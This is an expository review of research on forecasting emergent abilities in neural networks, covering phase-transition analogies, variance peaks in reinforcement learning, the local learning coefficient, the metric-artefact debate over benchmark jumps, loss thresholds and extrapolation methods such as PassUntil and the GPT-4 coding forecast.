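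None of this work tests a warning signal. The 80 classifiers are already trained, so they can't show what changes before an ability appears. In the digit experiment, the penalty holds the exponent at the critical value throughout training, so the network is always near criticality and can't approach it before gaining a particular new ability.

### From fragments to words

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* looks for a transition during the training of a 3.6-million-parameter network that learns to write Shakespeare one character at a time. The study tracks the length and variety of the words the network produces, and how many of them are real. It also compares the word statistics with a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent random events. A Poisson distribution's variance equals its mean, so a variance below the mean indicates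 that the counts are more regular than chance would produce.

Early in training, these measures all changed abruptly at the same time, as the output went from fragments to coherent words. The training and validation losses showed no such change. But the measures describe the words whose appearance defines the transition, so they detect it only as it happens.

The scoring may also explain why only the word statistics jumped. One wrong letter makes a whole word wrong, just as one wrong cell makes a whole sequence wrong in Guo and Liu's automata. If letters are independent, a network that gets 80% of them right produces 33% of five-letter words correctly, and one that gets 95% right produces 77%. The loss measures progress on letters, so it would change less steeply. The study also used only one network size, so it can't show whether the change sharpens with size, as a phase transition should.

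### Variance peaks in reinforcement learning

Many current language models learn to reason through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes many solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the more successful kinds of solution more probable. In *Learning-at-Criticality in Large Language Models for Quantum Field Theory and Beyond* (2025), Cai, Hu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a single addition problem with seven-digit numbers in base 7. Its accuracy on that problem rose in a sharp S-curve. Its accuracy on 128 new problems peaked at about 7% near the steepest point of that curve, then fell as the model overfitted.

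To explain the jump, Cai and colleagues built a much simpler system, a random network of 8,000 nodes. A solution is a random walk from a question node to an answer node, and training strengthens the links that successful walks use. Accuracy again rose in an S-curve, and the variance of the walks' lengths peaked at the transition. The researchers compare this peak to the one in the heat capacity of liquid helium as it becomes a superfluid, and conclude that the transition is continuous.

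*Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (Hu, Cai et al., 2025) extends the random network to 128 problems that share the same links. Walks that need the same next step reinforce each other, and walks that need different ones compete until one wins. The surviving links form a sparse tree in which many questions lead into a few shared routes. Late in training, accuracy on individual problems still rose abruptly, and each rise coincided with a peak in the variance of path length.

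These variance peaks come from the random network. Hu and colleagues found that accuracy and average solution length in a real language model with 1.5 billion parameters followed a similar course to those in the random network.

Hu and colleagues also give a simpler explanation for the peak. When nearly all walks fail, or nearly all follow one good route, their lengths are similar. The lengths vary most when failures and successes are mixed. If every successful walk has the same length and every failed walk runs to the maximum, the variance in length is p(1 − p)d², where p is the accuracy and d is the difference between the two lengths.

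| Accuracy | Variance, relative to its peak |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 10% | 36% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 36% |

The variance must therefore peak at 50% accuracy, whether or not the system has a phase transition. The peak is also no use as a warning, because an observer can recognise it only after the variance has started to fall, when the model already succeeds in more than half of its attempts. The earlier rise in variance gives no more warning than the accuracy, which anyone able to measure the variance can also measure. Between 1% and 5% accuracy, the variance grows 4.8-fold while the accuracy grows fivefold.

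Evidence for critical fluctuations, beyond this mixture, would need to show that the peak grows with the size of the network and that the lengths of the successful walks alone also become more variable. Cai and colleagues report that long walks follow a power law near the transition, but its exponent is only 0.16. A power law with that exponent falls by just 31% over a tenfold range of lengths, and the walks stop at 200 steps, so it is hard to distinguish from a nearly flat distribution with a cut-off. Hu and colleagues plot only problems that the network eventually learned, so their plots don't show how often the variance rises on a problem that it never learns.

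Rare successes look more promising as a precursor. In a second experiment, Cai and colleagues taught an 8-billion-parameter model to evaluate sums from quantum field theory. At first, it never solved one difficult type. After training on easier sums, it succeeded in about 0.01% of attempts at that type, and reinforcement learning on the same type then raised this to about 50%. The rare successes mattered because reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce if every attempt fails.

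An evaluator could have measured the 0.01% success rate before the second stage of training began, but it would have taken many attempts. A test of 100 attempts would have had a 1% chance of producing any success, and a 95% chance would have required about 30,000. A rare success shows only that training could amplify the ability. Estimating how often training does so would require testing many tasks with similarly low starting rates, including some on which training fails.

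Hu and colleagues also used a visible turning point in training, when reward growth slows and solutions stop getting shorter and begin to lengthen. A brief round of ordinary training on the model's own correct solutions at that point improved its later performance, especially when it could make many attempts at each problem. The same intervention at step 400 caused a sharp temporary drop instead. The turning point therefore gives some information about the model's current state, but it does not predict when the model will master a particular problem.

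### Collapses and conversations that tip

Reinforcement learning can also destroy an ability abruptly. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) examines training in which the model scores its own answers, with no program to check them against the correct ones. Above a threshold number of training problems, the model comes to give the same answer to every problem. Its self-assessed reward rises to the maximum while its accuracy falls to chance.

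This study does compare runs with and without the transition. The chance of collapse rises from 0 to 1 as the number of problems grows severalfold, and near the threshold, runs with identical settings can go either way. The threshold is proportional to the strength of the coupling between problems raised to the power −2.2, so halving the coupling multiplies the threshold by about 4.6. A single constant, fitted once, is enough to predict the threshold in the other configurations. Models that start out confident enough never collapse. A developer could use such a law to choose safe settings before training, but near the threshold it gives only a probability for any one run. Because the outcome is settled early, a useful warning would also have to come early.

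Johnson and Huo (*Patterns*, October 2026) give a tipping formula for another event, in which a language model's outputs turn undesirable during a conversation. The model's weights stay fixed during a conversation and only the text it responds to changes, whereas a model that gains an ability in training has acquired new weights. Even a perfect formula for tipping in conversations would therefore not predict when a model gains an ability in training. A fair test of the formula would need conversations that never tip, not training runs.

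### A ratio to a critical value

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, proposes a signal that needs no labels and no knowledge of the ability. A separate statistical model, called a probe, observes the network's internal states and tries to describe them as a set of clusters. The probe does not influence the network. Its precision β is 1 divided by the variance within a cluster, so a higher β means tighter clusters. The critical value is

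β_c = 1/v

where v is the variance of the internal states along the direction in which they spread most. If v is 4, then β_c is 0.25. A probe whose clusters have a variance of 8 has β = 0.125, and the ratio β/β_c is 0.5. The best it can do is to place all the cluster centres at the same point. If the clusters tighten to a variance of 2, the ratio is 2, and the centres move apart.

Near the threshold, the distance x between the centres follows

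dx/dt = (β − β_c)x − αx³

with α positive. Below the threshold, a small separation shrinks at the rate β_c − β, which goes to zero as the ratio approaches 1. This is critical slowing down, but it happens in the arrangement of the probe's centres. Whether the network gains an ability at the same time is a separate question that only experiments can answer.

Yang tested the ratio on an image network that learns without labels, using one healthy run and four deliberately altered runs. For one altered run, Yang removed a step that helps prevent the network's representations from collapsing. The logarithm of the ratio differed from the healthy run's by 0.5 at epoch 2 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Cluster accuracy, which measures how well the network groups images of the same kind, did not differ by 5% until epoch 10. The difference therefore appeared in the ratio about 8 epochs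 before it appeared in accuracy, in a run of 50 epochs. The altered run finished at about 25% accuracy, compared with 55% for the healthy run.

A second changed run, which used batches of 32 images instead of 256, separated from the healthy run just as early and finished at about 70%. Separation therefore preceded both a decline and an improvement. The other two changed runs collapsed from the start, so there was no lead time to measure.

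Yang acknowledges running only one seed per condition and choosing the thresholds of 0.5 and 5% after seeing the results. Without a second healthy run, nobody can tell how often two healthy runs would drift 0.5 apart by chance and cause a false alarm. The method also compares each run with a healthy twin, which a developer training one large model doesn't have.

Grokking runs provide a better test of false alarms. In all 15 runs, the ratio passed 1 between steps 34 and 60. Twelve later generalised, at average steps ranging from 1,250 to 38,150 depending on the settings. The three without weight decay did not, although their ratios ended higher than in any run that generalised. These three might have generalised later, because Yang stopped them at step 50,000, and in a longer experiment networks with weak weight decay took 88,000 or 147,000 steps on average.

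The ratio's passing 1 is little help in predicting timing in either case. Yang argues that the ratio and the weight decay together predict roughly when grokking will happen, with the waiting time proportional to the weight decay raised to the power −1.23. But the ratio crossed 1 at about step 36 whatever the weight decay, so only the weight decay accounts for differences in the predicted time. Like the commutator defect, the ratio gives a long lead because it always changes early, but it doesn't indicate how long the wait will be.

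The paper's title refers to a more convincing forecast, though it is about which parts of a network turn out well. Yang trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a language model's internal states into simpler features. After 5% of training, Yang ranked the features by purity, meaning how exclusively each one responded to a single part of speech, such as nouns. The top tenth ended with an average purity of 0.82 and the bottom tenth with 0.47, while randomly chosen text would score 0.22. The rank correlation between early and final purity was 0.41 over three seeds, so the early ranking only partly predicts the final one.

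### The local learning coefficient

A last group of studies measures the shape of the loss surface around the current weights. The local learning coefficient describes how quickly the region of nearly optimal weights shrinks as the standard for "nearly optimal" becomes stricter. If the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum is roughly proportional to ε^c for small ε, then c is the coefficient. (The full formula can also include a logarithmic factor.)

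With a single weight w and a loss of w², the region runs from −√ε to √ε, so its length is proportional to ε^0.5 and c is 0.5. With a loss of w⁴, the length is proportional to ε^0.25 and c is 0.25. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first region 100-fold and the second only tenfold. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to the coefficient. A low coefficient therefore means that many changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged, and researchers treat it as a sign of a simpler solution. Ordinary measures of curvature would miss part of this, because w⁴ has zero curvature at w = 0, just as a flat line does.

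Nobody can compute the volume directly for a real network. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the coefficient by starting from a checkpoint and moving the weights with random noise, while pulling them back towards the checkpoint. If the loss stays low on average, the coefficient is low. They did this throughout the training of two transformers: a language model with about 3 million parameters and a smaller network that learns to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its input.

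They then looked for plateaus, where the coefficient briefly stops rising or falling, and used these to divide each run into stages. The language model's run had five stages. The model first learned which tokens commonly follow each other and then longer common phrases. Previous-token heads formed in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth, the order that Howe's alarm relies on. Most stages in both networks coincided with a recognisable change in structure or behaviour, and runs with other random seeds divided similarly.

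This is good evidence that the coefficient reflects real changes inside a network, but the method uses the record of a completed run. Hoogland and colleagues smoothed each curve before locating the plateaus, and a plateau can be recognised only after the curve moves again. They looked for matching changes in the network after drawing the boundaries. A forecaster would have to identify a plateau while it is still under way, then predict which ability comes next and when.

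The theory that inspired the method also gives a reason to expect little warning. It comes from Bayesian statistics and describes which solution is most probable after n training examples. The preferred solution has the lowest value of approximately

n × loss + c × ln n

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a coefficient of 10, while a more complex one has a loss of 0.49 and a coefficient of 20. The simple solution has the lower total with 1,000 examples (569 against 628), but the complex one does with 20,000 (9,998 against 10,099). The preferred solution changes at about 9,100 examples. Until then, its coefficient stays at 10, so monitoring it would give no warning of the change. Someone who knew the loss and coefficient of both solutions could calculate the switching point, but they would need to have already found the second solution. Gradient descent is also not Bayesian inference,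 and Hoogland and colleagues use the theory only as an analogy.

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues applied this trade-off to a case where both solutions are known. Each transformer received examples of a linear rule and had to predict the next value. The number of different rules in training ranged from 1 to 32,768, and one more transformer received new rules without limit. A transformer can memorise the training rules or learn a general method that also works on new ones. With intermediate numbers of rules, the transformers first approached the general method and then turned towards memorising, so their performance on new rules improved and then worsened.

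This is a better comparison than a single run because it covers a range of settings, and the turn away from the general solution occurs in only some of them. Carroll and colleagues' estimates of the competing solutions' coefficients support the trade-off, in which the general solution is simpler but less accurate on the training rules, so longer training favours memorising. They date the turn to the step with the lowest loss on new rules, which an observer can identify only after that loss has begun to rise. To forecast the turn, they would have to predict that step from the two solutions' losses and coefficients before the run reached it.

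## Benchmark jumps in language models and the dispute over metrics

The comparison with phase transitions became widely known through jumps in performance between finished models. In 2022, several groups tested families of language models on standard sets of questions, called benchmarks, and reported many such jumps. A year later, critics replied that many of them came from how researchers scored the answers.

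### How phase transitions entered the debate

In early 2022, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argued in the essay *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* that larger systems would differ from current ones in kind. He compared them to uranium, which starts a nuclear reaction only when enough of it is packed densely together, and to a road where traffic flows smoothly until more cars cause a jam. If neural networks behave similarly, tests on today's models are a poor guide to future ones. The analogies make such changes plausible, but developers can't use them to predict which abilities will change or at what model size.

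In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues point out that a language model's overall loss falls predictably with size, while its score on a single task can jump, much as daily weather varies more than seasonal averages. One of their examples is how DeepMind's Gopher models scored on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. Every Gopher model with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, where guessing gives 25%, and the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%.

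Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected many more cases and popularised the term "emergent abilities". Much of their evidence comes from BIG-bench, a benchmark of more than 200 tasks from many researchers. They sorted 210 of these tasks by hand according to how scores changed with model size.

| Pattern | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Smooth improvement | 58 |
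| Near chance until the largest GPT-3 or LaMDA model | 25 |
| Near chance until one of the PaLM models | 42 |
| No model better than chance | 45 |
| Other, such as too noisy or unrelated to size | 40 |

By this count, about a third of the tasks were emergent. Wei and colleagues found no clear trend in the types of task that were emergent. They suggested that the 45 tasks on which every model failed were good candidates for future emergence, but they did not give the model sizes or probabilities needed to make this a forecast.

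"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" also calls such a jump in ability a phase transition, meaning a dramatic change that nobody would have foreseen by examining smaller systems. This definition depends on what an observer can foresee, whereas physicists define a phase transition by how a system behaves as it grows very large. A jump can therefore be a phase transition in the paper's sense but not in the physicists' sense.

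The Word in Context task shows how hard it was to predict benchmark jumps. In this task, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one solved example. Its developers suspected that the architecture or training objective was the cause and suggested a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later did better than chance at 540 billion parameters, without the major changes they had suggested.

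### Three-digit addition

The best-known example is arithmetic in GPT-3, the family of models OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The prompt contains a few solved sums followed by a new one, such as "What is 556 plus 497?". The answer counts only if every digit is right. The scores below come from Ganguli and colleagues, and the compute figures come from Wei and colleagues.

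| Parameters | Training compute, in arithmetic operations | Correct three-digit sums |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6 billion | Up to 4.8 × 10²¹ | Under 1% |
| 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 8% |
| 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 80% |

OpenAI trained no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so nobody knows how steep the curve is inside that 13-fold gap.

The largest model had also not simply learned to add. According to a survey on GPT-3 (2022), it got 100% of two-digit sums right, 80% of three-digit sums, 26% of four-digit sums and 9% of five-digit sums. A model that had learned the school method would do nearly as well on five digits as on three. If it got each digit right 93% of the time, it would get about 80% of three-digit answers and 70% of five-digit answers right, not 9%. Accuracy per digit therefore fell on longer sums, and the model size at which "addition" appears depends on which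 sums the evaluator chooses.

### The metric objection

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that a smooth improvement can look like a jump if the score gives no credit for partly correct answers. The BIG-bench team had already noticed that accuracy could jump while the loss on the same task did not. Schaeffer and colleagues turned this observation into a model with testable predictions. Their paper won an outstanding-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

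Their derivation starts from a loss per token that falls as a power law in the number of parameters N:

loss = (N/c)^α

where c is positive and α is negative. The probability of a correct token is then

p = e^(−loss)

If an answer has L tokens, all of them must be right, and errors are independent, the exact-match rate is about p^L. The expected number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p), which changes in direct proportion to p. For a 20-token answer:

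| Accuracy per token | Expected wrong tokens | Exact-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.82 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.80 to 0.90 halves the number of token errors, but the model still fails to produce an exact match almost nine times in ten. A rise of only four points, from 0.95 to 0.99, more than doubles the exact-match rate.

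Small test sets and a shortage of large models also make the curve look sharper. On a 100-question test, a model with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of scoring zero, which looks like a complete lack of ability. The shortage of large models leaves wide gaps in the curve, such as the one between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

The formula can reproduce the GPT-3 curve only if the loss on arithmetic fell very fast. For the exact-match rate to rise from 8% to 80%, the loss per token has to fall about 11-fold, whatever the length of the answer. GPT-3's rate rose this much over a 13-fold increase in size, which corresponds to an α of about −0.93. With the same α, the formula gives 0.6% at 6 billion parameters, consistent with the observed "under 1%". By contrast, in Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 scaling law, a 13-fold increase in size lowers a model's overall loss by only about 18%.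 The difference is partly because nobody can predict ordinary text perfectly, while a sum has only one right answer. Exact-match scoring hid early progress in arithmetic, but it does not explain why the loss on arithmetic fell so quickly.

### Testing the objection

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their account on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, using the four GPT-3 models then available through OpenAI's interface (350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters). They scored the same answers first by exact match and then by edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct an answer. If the correct answer is 1053, an answer of 1043 has an edit distance of 1 but scores zero on exact match.

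Scores on longer answers jumped under exact match but improved smoothly under edit distance. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts. This is good evidence that the smaller models had some ability to do the tasks. It is weaker evidence that ability improves smoothly with scale, because the family has no model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, and a sudden improvement could occur within that 26-fold gap.

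"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" surveyed BIG-bench using an emergence score from the benchmark's developers. The score divides the difference between the best and worst results by the typical change from one model size to the next. If increasingly large models get results of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 40, the score is 40, while results of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 give a score of only 4. At most five of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. More than 92% of the emergent abilities on a list that Jason Wei had compiled by hand appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives full credit if the right option has the highest probability and none otherwise.

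The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-bench tasks use those two metrics. If nearly all of them do, most emergent abilities would appear under those metrics even if the choice of metric had no effect. Comparing metrics on the same tasks is more informative. LaMDA, a Google model family, showed jumps on some tasks scored by multiple-choice grade. The jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored those tasks with the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the model's probabilities.

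Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps on purpose in image networks by changing how they scored them. In one family of networks trained to compress and reconstruct photographs, average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only reconstructions with an error below a chosen cutoff, the same networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly. They produced a similar jump with handwritten characters by requiring a network to classify several images in a row correctly. These experiments show that scoring can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model.

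Schaeffer and colleagues leave open the possibility that language models can have emergent abilities, but they warn that researchers who search many combinations of task, metric and model family will find some jumps by chance. They put the number of combinations in BIG-bench at about a million. The figures they multiply (220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families) give 88,000, which is still large enough for the warning to hold.

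### Jumps that remain under smoother scores

Wei and colleagues had considered the same explanation and thought it incomplete. On three tasks that require a written answer, they tried several metrics that give partial credit, and the jump remained under all of them. This evidence is not very strong, because two of those metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, reward matching sequences of words. Schaeffer and colleagues later showed in simulations that both fall steeply when the error rate per token rises only slightly.

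Their analysis of the loss is more useful. On six emergent BIG-bench tasks, LaMDA's loss improved with size while its accuracy stayed near chance. On the three tasks with written answers, the loss, a smooth measure, also began to fall faster at the size where accuracy rose sharply. On the three multiple-choice tasks, the early improvement came from larger models giving less extreme probabilities, which lowered the loss on right and wrong options alike. The models began to favour the right options only beyond a certain size.

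A model's Brier score, where lower is better, can improve even if the model has learned nothing about which option is right. With four options, a model that guesses at random with complete certainty scores 1.5 on average, while one that gives every option a probability of 25% scores 0.75. A smoothly improving Brier score is therefore evidence of growing ability only once it falls below the score for uniform guessing.

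*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) applied this check to MMLU and to C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese. The Brier score improved from the start of training but did not fall below 0.75 until accuracy began to rise. The probability of the correct option showed the same threshold. For these two tests, at least, smooth scoring does not remove the change.

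Another, practical reply is that even if the arithmetic is right, users often need the whole answer. A program with one wrong line may not run, and a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. In the 20-token example, a user would notice a large difference between a model that succeeds 12% of the time and one that succeeds 82%, however smoothly the accuracy per token rose. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves say that the best metric may depend on human preferences, which could have thresholds of their own.

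The objection that sudden benchmark jumps come from the choice of metric matters more for predicting the jumps than for their consequences. If accuracy per token rises smoothly, a developer can extrapolate it and convert it into an exact-match rate, but the conversion magnifies errors. For a 20-token answer, a forecast of 0.95 per token, plus or minus 0.02, gives an exact-match rate anywhere between 23% and 54%. The method also requires a correct answer to compare with token by token, which many open-ended tasks don't have.

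### Thresholds in training loss

Du and colleagues proposed using pretraining loss, the average error in predicting ordinary text, instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whether they had reached it through size or longer training.

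On eight benchmarks, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems), it stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then climbed gradually. The shared threshold is surprising because the tests are so different. Du and colleagues suspect that these four are harder. The multiple-choice format is probably not the cause, since RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the beginning.

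The loss threshold explains why the size at which an ability appears varies so much between model families. With a fixed amount of data, the loss is roughly

L(N) = L_∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where N₀ and α are positive constants and L_∞ is the lowest loss that any model size could reach with that data. If an ability needs a loss below η, the smallest model that has it has

N₀ × (η − L_∞)^(−1/α)

parameters. Suppose that η is 2.2, α is 0.3 and L_∞ is 1.8. If more data lowers L_∞ to 1.7, the required size falls by about half. This fits an observation by Wei and colleagues, who list 14 BIG-bench tasks on which PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. They suggest better training data as one possible reason.

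For early warning, a loss threshold is more convenient than a size threshold because developers can follow the loss throughout training. They can estimate when a larger model trained on the same data will cross the threshold, but only after another model has crossed it. Du and colleagues' 28 smaller models, which trained on at most 500 billion tokens, stayed close to chance on all four of the late benchmarks, so a developer who had only those models would have seen no sign that performance would start to rise at a loss of 2.2. The threshold also depends on the training text and on how the model divides text into tokens, so it doesn't carry over to another developer's models.

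At 2.2, scores begin to climb gradually from chance rather than jump. The order parameter in a second-order transition behaves similarly, but Du and colleagues did not test whether the change gets sharper in larger models. They used smooth scores only for the two exams, so the threshold in mathematics could still partly result from exact-match scoring.

### Two groups of results

Most of this evidence comes from one training run per model size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports results from many models of each size, trained with different random seeds. In one task, models trained on addition had to add longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes, the models split into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group, with few in between.

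The same range of sizes could therefore give a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on the seed. The curve looks smooth while successive models fall into the same group, and it jumps when one falls into the other. Suppose that runs score either 10% or 90%, and that over five model sizes the share of high-scoring runs rises from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score then rises in a straight line from 18% to 82%. A developer who trains one model per size sees only scores of 10% and 90%, and chance largely determines where the change occurs.

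This complicates both sides of the dispute. The jump in an individual run is real, because the models in the two groups differ greatly in ability. But the model size at which it occurs in a single series depends partly on chance, and training the series again with new seeds could move it. A forecaster can then try to predict the probability that the next model lands in the high group. In Baherwani and colleagues' Pythia experiments, the same copying skill also appeared at very different times across seeds.

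A first-order transition should also produce two separate groups at its threshold, but finding both groups at many sizes does not show that the change sharpens as the system grows.

### Why an S-curve is not enough

*Phase-Transitional Scaling*, a 2025 proposal, claims most directly that emergent abilities are phase transitions. It models each ability as an S-shaped curve with two parameters, threshold and sharpness. Across 12 abilities, the S-curve fitted in 47 of 48 comparisons. The complexity of the data accounted for 89% of the variation in threshold, and training dynamics for 76% of the variation in sharpness. The proposal also reports that curves from different architectures collapse onto a single curve that explains 94% of the variance, and that its predictions on new data were four times as accurate as those of power laws.

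The result on thresholds would be useful if it holds for new abilities, because a developer could measure the complexity of the data before training. The case for a phase transition is much weaker, because the formula p^L from Schaeffer and colleagues also gives an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of model size, even though it describes models that improve smoothly throughout.

The collapse is less impressive if each curve may have its own threshold and sharpness, because shifting any logistic curve by its threshold and rescaling it by its sharpness produces the same standard curve. This is true whether the curve describes a magnet or the share of students who pass an exam after a given number of hours of study. When physicists collapse curves from systems of different sizes, they use a single threshold and one set of exponents for all the curves, so the curves can fail to line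 up.

Power laws are also an easy baseline to beat because they have no upper limit, while accuracy can't exceed 100%. A more informative comparison would be with other S-shaped formulas, including the one based on smoothly improving accuracy per token.

The proposal links its S-curves to three theories: a finite-size mean-field model, percolation, and noise that pushes training over a barrier. These theories have different consequences for early warning, since percolation is a continuous transition, while a jump caused by noise may come with no warning. A developer cannot use an S-curve that fits all three to determine which kind of transition to expect.

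Finite-size scaling could distinguish a phase transition from an effect of scoring. This test can't use the usual benchmark curve, because model size is both the control parameter and the system size. Researchers would need to vary something else at each model size, such as the amount of training data, and measure how much it must increase to raise the average score from 10% to 90%.

That range should shrink as the models get larger if the jump is a phase transition, but stay the same if the metric explains it. Going from 10% to 90% exact match always requires a 22-fold fall in the loss per token. If the loss follows the same power law in data at every model size, that fall always requires the same proportional increase in data. Even a test with five model sizes, ten amounts of data and ten seeds would require 500 training runs, which is feasible for small networks but not for models like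 GPT-3.

### Emergence as a simpler description

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) raise a different objection to the debate in *Large Language Models and Emergence*. They argue that in complexity science, an emergent property is one that a few high-level variables can describe in place of a system's many detailed parts. For instance, the pressure and temperature of a gas summarise the motion of a vast number of molecules. By this standard, a sudden or surprising rise in a score is not enough to show emergence, and an emergent property need not appear suddenly.

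GPT-3's higher addition scores mean only that it got more sums right. To call the ability emergent in this sense, researchers would need to find a compact process inside the model that explains its answers, including its errors on longer sums. The rotation algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found in a small network comes much closer, because five frequencies account for most of what the network does. Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent abilities from emergent intelligence, which they associate with solving problems faster and with fewer resources. By that measure, a model that needs far more parameters to add slightly longer numbers is a poor example of emergent intelligence.

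The complexity-science standard is demanding, and an ability could be dangerous without meeting it. But the standard is useful for forecasting, because the parts of a known process can serve as precursors, as the previous-token head did in Howe's benchmark.

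## Forecasting a larger model's abilities from smaller ones

Developers can also forecast an ability without a theory of phase transitions or knowledge of which process inside the model produces it. They measure smaller models, fit a curve to the results and extend the curve to a larger model. But if an ability seems to appear suddenly, the smaller models all score zero and there is no trend to fit. Most work in this area is therefore about getting usable measurements from models that appear to lack the ability.

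### Counting rare successes

As the dispute over metrics showed, a model can score zero on a test and still have some of the ability being tested. For example, a model with a true success rate of 0.1% has about a 90% chance of failing all 100 attempts.

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) devised a test called PassUntil, which samples answers to a problem until the model has succeeded r times. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. They set r to 1 or 2 and gave up after a large number of attempts, such as 100,000.

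With so few successes, the estimate is noisy and, on average, too high. If the true rate is 0.1% and K is the number of attempts needed for one success, the average of 1/K is about 0.7%, because an early lucky success raises the average far more than a late one lowers it. Requiring two successes brings the average estimate down to about 0.2%. Part of this error cancels when the small and large models take the same test, but the results are still not plain success rates.

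To extrapolate, Hu and colleagues assume, as the metric objection does, that the loss per token is a power law in the number of parameters N. For a whole answer, this gives

success rate = exp(−cN^(−α))

with c and α positive. The negative logarithm of the success rate therefore shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in size. Suppose that it halves each time:

| Parameters | −ln(success rate) | Success rate |
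|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 1 billion | 4.6 | 1% |
| 10 billion | 2.3 | 10% |
| 100 billion | 1.15 | 32% |

An ordinary test would find almost nothing in the two smaller models, yet their success rates are enough to fix the whole curve.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and one on code mixed with other text. They fitted the curve to the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to predict how the largest would perform. The tasks were HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, and two BIG-bench tasks, one about dates and one about guessing films from emojis.

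| Task | Measured rate | Error with one curve for the whole task | Error with a curve for each problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code series | 5.99% | +9.3% | −0.05% |
| HumanEval, mixed series | 4.28% | +21% | +2.9% |
| Dates, mixed series | 0.35% | +9.0% | +1.7% |
| Films, mixed series | 0.26% | −8.7% | +19% |

The 0.05% error emphasised in the abstract is the best of four results. The extrapolation was also short, to a model with 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest one in the fit, or about 2.6 times the training compute.

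The formula failed on eight further tasks, in which the model has to follow deliberately unnatural patterns in the prompt. On five of them, performance improved faster and faster with size, so a forecast from the smaller models would have been too low. Hu and colleagues call this "accelerated emergence" and fitted curves to it only afterwards. On the other three tasks, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts.

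Hu and colleagues show that a task with several steps should produce the opposite pattern, because the hardest step eventually limits progress. They instead hypothesize that a network contains more than one circuit that can solve the problem. Suppose one circuit succeeds in 1% of attempts and improves slowly as the model grows, while another succeeds once in a million attempts and improves quickly. Tests on small models would measure almost only the slowly improving circuit. A curve based on two circuits fit the data better, but it has more adjustable constants, and they describe their validation as superficial.

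PassUntil doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, because guessing succeeds 25% of the time, which hides improvements of less than a percentage point. Models can succeed by luck on other tasks too, so Hu and colleagues removed films whose titles are common words, such as "it", that a model could produce by accident. An evaluator who samples 100,000 answers has to know how often a model with no relevant skill would succeed.

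### The GPT-4 coding forecast

The best-known forecast of this kind appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Before training had finished, OpenAI registered predictions of how often GPT-4 would solve HumanEval problems, using only information from before the run. It extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute C, using the curve

−(average of ln(pass rate)) = αC^(−k)

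where α and k are positive constants. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well the smaller models did on them. The published curve, for the third-easiest group, predicted GPT-4 very accurately. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

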